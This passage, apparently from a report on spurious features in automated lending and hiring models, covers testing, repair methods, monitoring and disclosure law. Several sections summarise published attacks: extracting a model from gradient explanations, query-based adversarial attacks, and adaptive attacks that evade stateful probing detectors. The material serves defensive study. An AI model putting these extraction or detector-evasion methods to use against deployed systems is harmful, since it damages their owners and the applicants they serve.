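| Expert: DeepSeek | +0.5% (not significant) | +1.5% | +2.0% |
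| Expert: Llama | +2.0% | +1.7% | +3.7% |
| Expert: Mistral | +0.5% (not significant) | +2.9% | +3.3% |

The wording had a significant effect in all eight cases, while the name, title and pronouns did in only four. An employer that responded to the original result by deleting names would leave much of the gap. It would also overlook the feature that applicants can most easily exploit, since anyone can rewrite their own description.

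The study also shows why testers should check that an edit conveys what it is meant to. When the researchers asked four models to identify the group from the full résumé, they recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White versions 8%. A comparison with the White version is therefore mostly a comparison with a résumé that gives no clear sign of race.

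Random variation can also look like an effect. The models also recommended jobs, and the top-five lists for the male and female versions of a résumé had an overlap of only 0.13 to 0.37, where 1 means identical lists. In a small check on eight other résumés, GPT-4o-mini's lists had an overlap of 0.52 when it answered the same request twice and 0.53 when the gender differed. The check found no sign that gender made that model's lists differ, but it did not cover the other four models.

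Language models that write the edits can introduce the same confusion. In an example from Arcuschin and colleagues, the casual loan applicant wants a holiday to "just relax and have some great times", while the formal one wants a "much-needed" holiday with the family. The formal version also adds a family and a need. An owner can guard against this with a control edit that rewrites the text just as heavily without changing the feature. If the control changes as many decisions as the real edit, the feature probably isn't the cause.

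The two résumé studies also found advantages for different groups, women in interview decisions and men in salary estimates. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different models, résumés and edits. But an owner whose system produces both interview decisions and salary estimates has to test both.

### Features nobody proposed

A paired test can only examine features on the list. Suppose the invented lender used the method of Arcuschin and colleagues and had a language model suggest features from 30 randomly drawn forms. There would be a 29% chance that none of the forms had a month-end date. Even if one did, the model would have to suggest testing the date.

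Ravuru and Srivastava also note that their search can only find patterns that fit into a line of code, which rules out most differences of topic or style. In the toxic comments, it found six of the eight identity groups that the dataset's creators had labelled, missing "male" and "female". A simpler search for the individual words most associated with toxicity found only insults and none of the eight groups.

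Different searches find different features, so an owner should combine several and let staff add their own suggestions, especially about how cases reach the system. To estimate what the list leaves out, the owner can have a colleague secretly plant a few spurious features in a copy of the training data, retrain the model, and count how many of them the searchers propose. Unlike the planted biases described above, these features would test the search for candidates as well as the statistics.

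### Effects that may be legitimate

A significant result establishes that a feature changes decisions, but we can't tell from the number of flipped decisions whether it should. For example, fluency in Spanish raised acceptance for a job whose description didn't mention languages, but speaking another language might still make someone a better employee.

Arcuschin and colleagues added fluency in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to 200 résumés each and ran them on four models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German changed it by between −2.5 and +2.0. Mandarin's effect ranged from zero to +5.5. If language skills alone explained the increase for Spanish, French and German should have helped about as much, so the researchers suspect that the models were partly responding to perceived ethnicity. The evidence is thin, because none of these effects passed the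 full test. The four models also didn't include QwQ-32B, the only model for which the Spanish effect had originally passed.

Insults raise the same problem in the other study. Of all the patterns for toxic comments, derogatory words such as "idiot" had the largest effect, at about 67 points. Ravuru and Srivastava treat any feature correlated with the answer as potentially spurious, so their method flagged these words along with mentions of religion and race. But an insult is often what makes a comment toxic, so a filter that learned to ignore insults would be worse at detecting toxic comments.

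To decide whether a feature is spurious, the owner has to go back to the definition. Mistakes in a loan application might predict default because they may be more common among people with less education and lower incomes. But correcting them wouldn't change the applicant's finances, so they are spurious. It is harder to tell whether a job applicant's language skills are spurious. An employer would need to know what the work involves, and ideally how well employees with and without those skills have done it.

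## Removing the dependence and watching for exploitation

Once an owner has confirmed that a spurious feature changes decisions, the obvious fix is to delete it. This works for the hypothetical lender, but it makes the model worse for some good borrowers.

### Repairing the lender's model

If the lender drops the date from its file and retrains, nobody can gain by waiting for the end of the month. But the vetted staff's repayments are still in the file, and the model can no longer link them to the date. Training instead raises the constant, which applies to every applicant, from −1.0 to about −0.91. Approvals on ordinary dates rise from 24% to about 26%, although nobody has become more likely to repay. Among the vetted staff, approvals fall from 76% to about 26%, and most of the people newly refused would have repaid. A held-out test would therefore still favour the model that uses the date.

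A better repair is to replace the date with what it stood for, which is whether the applicant passed the employer's vetting. The lender asks the employer which of its staff passed, adds that as a column to the file of past loans, and removes the date. After retraining, the new column has the weight of 2.0 that the date used to have, and accuracy on past loans stays the same. The model now predicts a 20% chance of repayment for an unvetted applicant with average income and debt of 0.3, whatever the day of the month.

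The new column has to replace the date column. The two are identical in the historical data, so training may split the weight between them if both are included.

Vetting measures the reliability that makes people repay, though passing a check doesn't itself cause repayment. The lender can safely use vetting because it keeps the record itself and applicants can't alter it. A box on the form marked "I have been vetted" would be as easy to exploit as the date. The repair takes staff time to reconstruct the record for past loans and keep it up to date, and the weight of 2.0 will be wrong if the employer relaxes its checks.

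### Features that nobody can delete

The wording of a résumé and the background of a video aren't columns in a file, so an owner can't just delete them. One alternative is to add *matched examples*, which are copies of training cases with the spurious feature changed and the outcome kept the same. If the lender copied every past loan with the opposite date, each date would have the same borrowers and the same results, so the date's weight would be zero. Deleting the date would work just as well for a form, but matched examples may be the only way to break the link between a spurious feature and the outcome in photographs.

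Another approach is to *rebalance* the data so that every combination of feature and outcome counts equally, but this only partly removes the dependence. Of 10,000 past loans, about 269 with month-end dates were repaid and 131 were not, while 3,138 with other dates were repaid and 6,462 were not. Making these four groups count equally lowers the date's weight only from 2.0 to about 0.56. In the rebalanced file, month-end borrowers repay exactly as often as the others even though their finances are worse on average, so training still gives the date a positive weight. The constant also rises to −0.28, which makes everyone look more reliable, so the lender would have to reset its threshold.

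Owners of large neural networks can try to remove the dependence by retraining just the last layer. The earlier layers detect properties of the input and the last one weighs them, so a small balanced set of cases may be enough to correct the weights. If the earlier layers never learned to detect the relevant property, the last layer has nothing useful to weigh.

Switching to a model with a readable rule can leave a spurious feature in place, as the lender's equation shows. But the owner can then read the rule to confirm that the feature is gone, since a model with no term for the date can't respond to the date.

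| Repair | What the owner needs | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the field | A feature that has its own field | Loses useful information, and another field may take its place |
| Replace it with what it stood for | Knowledge of why it predicted the outcome, and a record applicants can't set | Staff time |
| Add matched examples | A way to change the feature and nothing else | Faulty edits |
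| Rebalance groups | A label for the feature on every case, and enough rare cases | May only weaken the dependence |
| Retrain the last layer | A small balanced set that the model hasn't trained on | Fails if earlier layers miss the relevant property |
| Use a readable model | A few features with plain meanings | May be less accurate, and somebody still has to question each term |

### A comparison of repair methods

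Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods under difficult conditions. They used five collections of images, four of them in two versions, which makes nine datasets. The tasks and their spurious features were:

- the brightness of a small square, with the brightness of the background
- whether a celebrity is smiling, with the opacity of a watermark
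- whether a celebrity is blond, with gender
- whether tissue contains cancer, with the colour cast of the hospital's images
- the maturity of an ovarian follicle, with its size

Every dataset except the follicle one had only 800 images for training and 200 for *validation* (choosing between versions of a model). The rarest combination of class and spurious feature appeared in eight training images and two validation images.

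Two of the methods, last-layer retraining and *Group DRO*, don't use explanations. Group DRO trains the whole network and gives more weight to the group it currently gets most wrong. Two others find the direction in the network's internal numbers that corresponds to the spurious feature. One of them, *projection*, removes the component along that direction for every image, and the other retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it. The fifth generates counterfactual images that flip the model's decision. If an expert judges that an image's true class hasn't changed, the image is added to the training data with its original label.

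The table shows the published results averaged over the nine datasets, for runs in which the researchers gave correct group labels to the four methods that need them. The first column is the mean accuracy over the four combinations of class and feature, and the second is the accuracy on the worst combination.

| Method | All groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last layer | 68.8% | 35.8% |
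| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Projection | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| Penalty | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Added counterfactuals | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Adding counterfactuals ranked first on six of the nine datasets, but the method had some advantages. Bender helped develop it, and its "expert" was a model trained on balanced data, which gave it information the other methods lacked. The method failed on one version of the cancer images, where it left mean accuracy at 75.4% and lowered accuracy on the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not work out why. It also took the most computation to run, while projection usually took a minute or two once the settings were fixed.

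Last-layer retraining was tested at a disadvantage. Its developers recommend using cases the model hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images, usually only 32, to keep the comparison equal. The networks had already mostly memorised these images, so they made hardly any errors to learn from. On the follicle images, where the balanced set was larger, at 372 images, the method raised mean accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, almost as much as the best method did.

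A later comparison, using more data and networks already trained on other photographs, ranked the methods differently. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, the bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, of 74.1% without repair, 86.3% with Group DRO and 92.2% with last-layer retraining. Matched examples with exactly swapped backgrounds raised accuracy to 94.0%. When image-generating software made the edits instead, accuracy was only 80.0%, partly because many of the edits failed to change the background. An owner with labelled groups and plenty of data may therefore do well with last-layer retraining, the repair that takes the least computation, while one with eight examples of the rare case probably needs to create more.

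### Two obstacles in practice

Most repairs require someone to label which training cases contain the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels by clustering heatmaps, the technique that had exposed the source tag on the horse pictures. It worked reliably only for the squares. For blond hair they got no usable labels, and the clusters often reflected the colour of the background instead of gender. For the smiling faces, only a fifth of the 30 images that the clustering put in one rare group belonged there. Fully automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the clusters by hand, already knowing what they were looking for.

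Poor labels can make a repair harmful. With labels from clustering, the penalty method lowered mean accuracy on the follicles from 72.5% without repair to 68.8%.

It was also hard to choose the best version of a repaired model. If a rare group has two validation images, a model that guesses gets both right a quarter of the time, so an owner who tries 20 useless settings can expect about five to score perfectly on that group. This affected the penalty method most because it had many settings to tune.

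Delzer and Bender conclude that owners should judge repairs by accuracy within each group, and that Group DRO is generally preferable to last-layer retraining when data are scarce. They call for better ways to discover groups and select models, and suggest combining methods. They tested only one type of network, on images with two classes and one spurious feature at a time. The ranking may therefore not hold for loan forms or résumés.

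### Whac-A-Mole

Real data usually contain several spurious features. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset of car pictures with two spurious features, the background and an object beside the car. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. In training, 95% of city cars had a city background and 95% had a city object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appeared with country backgrounds and country objects, such as cows, at the same rates.

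The researchers then repaired the model using labels for the background only. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when a feature points to the wrong answer.

| Repair | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Group DRO | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Equal-sized groups | none | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Last layer | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |

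Every repair reduced the damage from a misleading background and increased the damage from a misleading object. Repairing for the object alone had the reverse effect. With equal-sized groups, the drop for a misleading background rose from 15.4 to 60.2 points. Li and colleagues named the pattern after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

The researchers also found in ordinary photographs that training a network to ignore one irrelevant feature can make it rely more on another. Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection, had learned to associate a watermark in Chinese characters with cardboard boxes, and training a network to ignore texture made it rely slightly more on the watermark. The researchers' remedy trains a separate last layer for each type of edited image and combines these layers according to which type a new picture resembles. On UrbanCars,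 it cut the three accuracy drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but the system's owner has to know beforehand which features to edit.

Alavi explained part of the effect in November 2026. Suppose a model adds 2.0 to the score for the right answer because of the car's shape, and adds or subtracts 1.5 for the background and 2.5 for the object. When only the object misleads, the total is 2.0 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 1.0, and the model is right. After a repair removes the background term, the total is 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the model is wrong. The object's weight hasn't changed, but the background had happened to offset part of it. When both features mislead, the repair raises the total from −2.0 to −0.5, so the worst case improves.

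For simple models of this kind, Alavi proved that repairing one more feature never lowers accuracy on the worst combination, though it can lower accuracy on others. Tests on bird photographs with a misleading background and watermark showed the same pattern. Repairing the background alone reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, but raised accuracy on the worst combination from 66.5% to 93.4%. Repairing both features raised accuracy on the worst combination to 98.2%.

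The proof assumes that the spurious features are independent of each other within each class. When they overlap, removing one can strengthen another. Suppose the lender's form also has a branch code, and the vetted employer's staff all applied through one branch that no one else used. Training might then give the date and the branch a weight of 1.0 each. If the lender deletes the date, the branch's weight rises to 2.0. *MiMu* (2025), which presents another method for repairing several shortcuts at once, leaves open how such features interact in general.

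### Why every repair needs new tests

In the branch code example, paired tests before the repair would show that changing the date flips 26% of decisions and that changing the branch code also flips 26%. After the lender deletes the date, changing the branch code flips 51%. The earlier result for the branch code no longer holds, so the lender has to retest every feature on its list, including those that passed.

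Tests based on decisions can miss a model's dependence on spurious features when more of those features overlap. Alavi trained networks on pictures with eight spurious features. Changing one seldom flipped a decision because the other seven outweighed it, and in three of five training runs a search for flipped decisions found none of the eight. A search that measured changes in the score found all of them. An owner who can read scores should therefore check them after a repair, even if no decision changes.

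Repairs can also introduce new faults if an edit changes something that matters. Alavi tested this by swapping in the wrong type of bird in some of the matched examples while keeping the original label. With only the background repaired, making 5% of the edits faulty reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Repairing both features made the model more tolerant of faulty edits. Checking a sample of edits by hand helps, but the sample has to be large. If a reviewer checks 50 edits and finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be nearly 6%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 edits with no faults.

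*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* criticises the usual evaluation of repairs because it mainly confirms that a model avoids the known shortcuts and doesn't show that the model now uses relevant features. New tests should include features that weren't on the original list and use cases that played no part in the repair. The owner should also report accuracy for each combination of features, since an average would have hidden the losses on UrbanCars.

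### Alerts based on explanations

Tests will miss some spurious features, and an employer that buys its screener may have to wait for the vendor to fix any it finds. In the meantime, the system's owner can watch its decisions for signs that an irrelevant feature is affecting them.

The lender could list the fields that should be irrelevant, log an attribution for each decision, and raise an alert whenever an approval depends on a listed field. For the month-end applicant with debt of 0.3, the date contributes 1.92 to a score of 0.64. Without that contribution the score would be −1.28, a refusal, so the software raises an alert. Rerunning each approved form with an ordinary date is a more direct check. It takes one extra run per field and, unlike attribution, doesn't depend on the choice of reference cases.

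This rule would have exposed the flaw in the lender's model in the first month. If 30,000 people apply each year, 1,200 forms have month-end dates, and about 590 of those are approved only because of the date. Until someone exploits the date, all the resulting alerts concern vetted staff. An alert is therefore evidence of a flaw in the model, not of wrongdoing by the applicant. The lender should respond by checking whether the applicant was vetted, because refusing everyone who triggers an alert would turn away its best customers.

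Exploitation shows up as a rise in the number of alerts. The lender normally gets about 49 a month, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the broker's 300 clients all start waiting for the end of the month, the lender gets about 12 more alerts each month. One month's increase could be chance, but after four months the total would be more than three standard deviations above normal.

Counting dates works faster. About 100 forms a month normally have a month-end date, with a standard deviation of about 10, and the broker's clients add 24. The cumulative excess passes three standard deviations after two months. This method requires only a record of how often each value appears, not an explanation. In practice, holidays, advertising campaigns and other events make counts vary more than chance would predict, so the lender should set the threshold from its own past months. The lender can also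 only count features it records, so nobody will notice a rise in a particular type of file name if the system discards file names.

### Published detection rates

Researchers have mostly studied a different kind of alert, which flags cases whose attributions look unusual. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) applied this approach to intrusion detection software for networks of connected devices. Under one type of attack, the detector missed 0.96% of manipulated inputs and raised false alarms on 0.45% of normal inputs, compared with 33.51% and 2.65% for an existing method.

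Even a false-alarm rate of 0.45% may be a burden if manipulation is rare. The lender would get about 135 false alarms a year. If 30 applicants a year manipulated their forms and the detector caught them all, more than four out of five alerts would be false.

Detection worked much less well in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024), which looked for unusual Shapley values in tabular data. For most attacks prepared on a surrogate model and then used on the real one, this method flagged fewer than 1% of the manipulated cases, because the model relied on much the same features as it did for normal cases. The lender would have the same problem, since a broker's client who waits for the end of the month gets the same attribution for the date as a vetted borrower. The alert described above works because somebody has decided that the date shouldn't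 matter, which comparisons with past cases can't establish.

### Detecting probing

An outsider searching for a weakness often submits many similar inputs. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of submissions to recognise such a search while it is under way. In the usual design, as described in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), the software compares each new submission with all the stored ones. If the new submission is too similar to any of them, the owner rejects it or bans the account.

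These detectors have worked well against attackers who ignore them but poorly against those who adapt. One detector, Blacklight, reduced the success rate of some leading attacks to 0%. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that an adaptive attack succeeded against Blacklight 77.63% of the time and against a similar detector, PIHA, 87.72% of the time. The paper's detector examines how whole sequences of submissions relate to each other, not just the closest match. It cut the adaptive attack's success rate to 4.08%, with false alarms on 0.04% of normal submissions.

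*MalProtect* (2023) reports a similar improvement for malware detectors. In most cases, earlier defences of this type failed to stop more than 60% of attacks. The new one failed to stop at most about 18%.

Like Blacklight before it, each new detector did well against the attacks that existed when its developers tested it. Owners should treat published detection rates as the best they can hope for, and expect them to fall once outsiders know a detector is there. Visible rejections help outsiders learn about it, so logging a suspicious run of submissions and reviewing it later may be wiser than blocking it at once. Owners should also compare submissions across accounts, because outsiders can easily open more.

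The attacks in the image study typically need hundreds or thousands of submissions, but an applicant who has heard about the month-end date needs only one. The broker learned of the date from 300 real clients whose forms have nothing unusual in common. Monitoring for probing would catch neither the applicant nor the broker. It works better for a screener or an online calculator that anyone can use as often as they like.

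Owners can also learn from honest applicants who resubmit nearly identical forms, for example to correct a typing error. If a lender refuses a form and then approves it with only the date changed, the two forms serve as a paired test of the date's effect. A lender that searches its records for such pairs may find a spurious feature that its staff had not thought to test.

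## Deciding who should see which explanation

An owner that finds a spurious feature has to decide whom to tell. If an explanation shows an owner or an applicant that a month-end date decided a loan, it also shows a broker how to get more loans approved. The owner can keep its explanations secret, publish them, or give different explanations to different people.

### What secrecy protects

Suppose the invented lender has discovered the effect of the date but needs a month to collect the vetting records and retrain its model. If it told all 2,500 of that month's applicants about the effect, and everyone who could gain by waiting did so, it would approve about 1,200 loans that it would otherwise refuse. Nearly 900 of those borrowers would default. If only the broker knew, the lender would make about 12 extra loans. Secrecy therefore protects both the lender and applicants who would otherwise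 get loans they can't repay.

Explanations also help outsiders look for weaknesses they haven't been told about. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied explanations based on the *gradient*, the rate at which the model's output changes as each feature increases. If a model adds up weighted features, its gradient is the list of weights. A lender using such a model would reveal its whole formula by returning the log-odds and their gradient for one form. An outsider who sees only scores needs four forms if the model has three features, and 101 if it has 100.

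They proved a similar result for neural networks with one layer of units between the input and the output. The gradient of such a network stays constant until a change in the input switches one of the units on or off. The attacker moves along a line of inputs, finds each switching point by repeated halving, and subtracts the gradient on one side from the gradient on the other. The difference gives that unit's weights except for their sign, which the attacker finds in a second step. With *h* units, the number of submissions grows roughly as *h* log *h*, however many features the input has. Without gradients, the number grows at least as fast as *h* times the number of features.

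In Milli and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, a copy of the network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only labels, according to *SoK*, a review of 25 attack studies (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026). Much of this gap arises because a gradient contains a number for every pixel, so each answer provides more information than a label.

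Counterfactual explanations help outsiders copy a decision system, because each one marks a point close to where the decision changes. In one reviewed study of census records, a copy built from 1,000 submissions agreed with the original in about 93% of cases. Offering several different counterfactuals gives applicants more choice, but it also makes copying easier.

Explanations can also make a model easier to mislead. Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, attacked a standard image network by making small changes to pixels. An attacker without an explanation estimates which way to change the pixels by trying random changes, while an explanation that provides a gradient gives the attacker a good first guess. The table shows the attack's success rate after a certain number of submissions.

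| What the attacker sees | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 6.7% | 10% | 20% |
| Scores and gradients | 76.7% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Decisions | 1.7% | 5.1% | 18.6% |
| Decisions and gradients | 61.0% | 98.3% | 100% |

(The two attacks had different goals and limits on the size of the change, so the upper rows aren't comparable with the lower ones.)

Some types of explanation help attackers more than others. LIME and some kinds of heatmap gave only limited help when they showed the size of each feature's influence without its direction. When the researchers copied a model trained on COVID-19 data, most explanations made little difference and some made the copy worse. Quan and colleagues say such attacks need more work before they are practical against systems that restrict access.

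These experiments are a good reason not to give anonymous users gradients and unlimited submissions. They are weaker evidence against giving a loan applicant one sentence of explanation, because they involve thousands of submissions and mostly images. But if that sentence names a spurious feature, such as the date, the applicant doesn't need to search for it. On a form with 20 fields and five alternative values for each, an applicant who can apply twice a year might otherwise need 50 years to try all 100 single-field changes.

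### Outsiders can produce their own explanations

One argument against secrecy is that outsiders can learn the rule anyway. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so an outsider who sees scores and can submit enough cases can run it without the owner's help. Oksuz and colleagues point out that this type of attack still works after an owner stops providing explanations. In one study they reviewed, attackers kept part of their advantage by using explanations they had worked out themselves.

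The review argues that the harm from an explanation is the difference it makes to an attacker who is otherwise in the same position:

Δ = M(with the explanation) − M(without it)

Here M measures the attacker's success, and the attacker has the same knowledge and number of submissions in both cases. Many published attacks don't isolate this difference, because the researchers also changed the search method or another part of the attack when they added explanations.

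Δ is close to zero for the broker, who can find the date by comparing approval rates across 300 clients, but it is large for a single applicant with two attempts a year. So the reply holds for organised outsiders but not for individuals. Keeping the date secret leaves the advantage with people who can afford a broker, and how long that lasts depends on how fast the news spreads.

Whether telling everyone about a trick removes its advantage depends on how the owner makes decisions. If an employer ranks candidates and all of them add the same sentence of praise, nobody gains a place, so telling everyone is fairer than leaving the trick to a few. The lender compares each applicant with a fixed threshold, so one applicant's gain doesn't cancel another's. If everyone knows about the date, the lender makes more bad loans.

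### When secrecy costs the owner accuracy

A second reply is that secrecy hurts the owner as well. Let err(f, g) be the share of wrong decisions when the owner uses rule f and applicants adapt to rule g. If applicants have to guess the rule and g is their guess, Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

err(f, g) − err(f, f)

A positive price means the owner would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule. The price was positive in the simulation with Prosper loans. In a simpler simulation with one feature, it was about 50 percentage points when applicants had seen very few cases and still about 30 points after 100 cases, although their guesses were nearly right by then.

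Ghalme and colleagues also proved a condition under which the price must be positive. In their model, secrecy changes results in only one direction: some people whom the owner would accept under a public rule are refused under a secret one. Let E be their share of all applicants. Secrecy corrects a mistake only if the public rule would have wrongly accepted the person, so it corrects at most err(f, f). The other refusals in E are new mistakes. It follows that

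price of opacity ≥ E − 2 × err(f, f)

For example, if a public rule is wrong for 10% of applicants and keeping it secret causes 25% of applicants to be refused, secrecy raises the error rate by at least 5 percentage points.

The same calculation gives a different answer for the invented lender. If it published its flawed rule, about 49% of all applicants would get approved by switching to a month-end date. That 49% consists of about 14% who would repay and about 35% who would default. Keeping the date completely secret causes mistakes on the first group and prevents them on the second, so the price of opacity is about −21 points.

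Ghalme and colleagues note that the price of opacity can be negative, as it is here, so this reply fails for a spurious feature that is easy to change and still affects decisions. But the 21-point benefit depends on nobody knowing about the date, and it shrinks as more people find out.

### Encouraging real improvement

The third reply is that people who know which features count can improve them. This argument works only if changing a feature also changes the true outcome, so it can't justify publishing a spurious feature.

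It does support publishing the lender's rule after the repair. Once vetting records have replaced the date, about 13% of refused applicants could get approved by paying off up to $2,000 of debt. If the model is right about the effect of debt, their chance of repaying would also rise slightly, to 50% from between 40% and 50%. The lender would still have to check documents, because publishing the rule also tells dishonest applicants which figures to falsify.

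So none of the three replies is a good reason for the lender to publish the date while it still affects decisions, but two are good reasons to publish the rule once the lender has repaired it. The owner should learn about the feature, remove its effect, and then disclose it. Without a deadline for disclosure, the owner would have a reason to put off the repair.

The lender may need hardly any secrecy, because it can immediately treat every form as if it had an ordinary date. Its staff can also check the vetting of the 50 or so applicants a month who would have been approved because of the date. An employer whose language model responds to praise has no such immediate fix, so it may need to keep the weakness confidential for longer and have people review the affected decisions.

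### What to show each audience

Oksuz and colleagues recommend identifying three people for every explanation: the one who asks for it, the one whose case it describes, and the one who might misuse it. One person may be all three, but an explanation can also reach an attacker if it leaks or the applicant shares it.

| Audience | What to provide | When | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's staff and independent auditors | The model, scores, training data and unlimited test runs | Before deployment and after every change | Leaks |
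| Affected person | The main reasons in their own case and a change that would really help | With the decision | Applicants pool their explanations |
| Public | The types of feature used, test results and a description of repaired flaws | After the repair, by a fixed date | Other owners may still use the flawed model |

Bordt and colleagues argued that auditors can't rely on explanations the system's owner has chosen, so auditors need to run the system themselves. An employer that buys a screening system should therefore make sure the contract allows auditors to test it.

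An affected person needs less detail, and a short list of reasons in plain words reveals less private information than exact numbers can. If the lender's attribution report gives −0.36 for debt, anyone who intercepts it and knows the weight of −1.2 can calculate that the applicant's debt is 0.3. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study in which attackers reconstructed people's data from Shapley values in a broadly similar way, using services from Google, Microsoft and IBM.

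Protective measures have had mixed results. In one of the reviewed studies, slightly altering the explanations changed the accuracy of the attacker's copy by at most 0.65 percentage points. In another, attackers who received counterfactuals produced with a formal privacy method could copy the system only slightly better than attackers who received none. The review concludes that no defence works against every attack.

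The broker can also collect the reasons sent to 300 clients, so the owner should treat anything it tells applicants as likely to become public. Before deployment, the owner should ask whether the system would still work if everyone knew the reasons it gives.

If the owner keeps a spurious feature secret until the system is repaired, affected people can't challenge its effect in the meantime. A job candidate marked down for a plain background wouldn't know what to complain about. The owner should therefore find the decisions that the feature changed and reconsider them without waiting for complaints.

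A public notice can then name the feature, the period when it affected decisions and the number of people affected. If other owners use the same model, the notice should wait until they have had time to repair it too. Publishing a simplified copy of the whole model is riskier than publishing a description. The owner can't withdraw the copy once it is public, and Oksuz and colleagues describe a case in which such copies revealed more about whose records were in the training data than the original model did.

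### The law in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's highest court clarified this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the company the case was brought against.

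The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, explains that a company that automatically assesses someone's credit must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because that isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

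A company can't withhold the information just by calling it a trade secret. It has to give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access whenever a trade secret is involved. This resembles the division by audience above, in which an independent examiner gets full detail and the applicant gets a shorter account.

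The press release mentions trade secrets and other people's protected data, but not fear of gaming. A lender that wants to hide the date to prevent gaming would probably have to argue that its rule is a trade secret. It could also follow the suggestion about different data by telling the refused applicant that less debt would have changed the result, which is true but doesn't reveal the date. But if the date counts as the applicant's personal data, an honest description of the data the lender used would have to include it.

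The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many of these duties, including Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the National Law Review, Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit assessment and employment. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. As of December 2026, Article 15 therefore doesn't require the lender to protect its model from manipulation.

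Even then, it may not apply if the lender is already using the model. The high-risk rules cover systems that were in use before the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Article 86 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act gives affected people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system. Its starting date was 2 August 2026, which the July amendment didn't change. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply to credit and employment until December 2027, so it is unclear whether applicants can use the right before then. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for requesting an explanation.

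The amended Act also lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights obtain documentation about a system through the authority that supervises it. The documentation may not reveal a spurious feature that the owner hasn't noticed, because finding one usually requires running tests.

### The law in the United States

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal* describes Regulation B as governing how lenders handle applications and communicate refusals. Lenders have to state the actual main reasons, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan. Regulation B doesn't cover hiring.

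The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency responsible for Regulation B, changed the regulation effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. One change removed the "effects test", which let applicants challenge a rule that disadvantaged a protected group even if the lender hadn't intended it. Spurious features often cause such unintended disadvantages, and without the test, the reasons in a refusal letter become more important for discovering those features.

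The letters could reveal the invented lender's flaw, depending on how the lender works out the main reasons. Suppose it compares each refused applicant with the average applicant and names the factors that lowered the score. About 9% of refused applicants with ordinary dates have better-than-average income and debt, and only the date counts against them. With 30,000 applications a year, the lender would have to send about 2,000 letters giving the application date as the reason.

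If it compares refused applicants with approved ones instead, the date is never the largest shortfall, and every letter gives income or debt as the main reason. With the first method, 2,000 people a year would learn how to exploit the model, but the staff who write the letters would probably notice the flaw within days.
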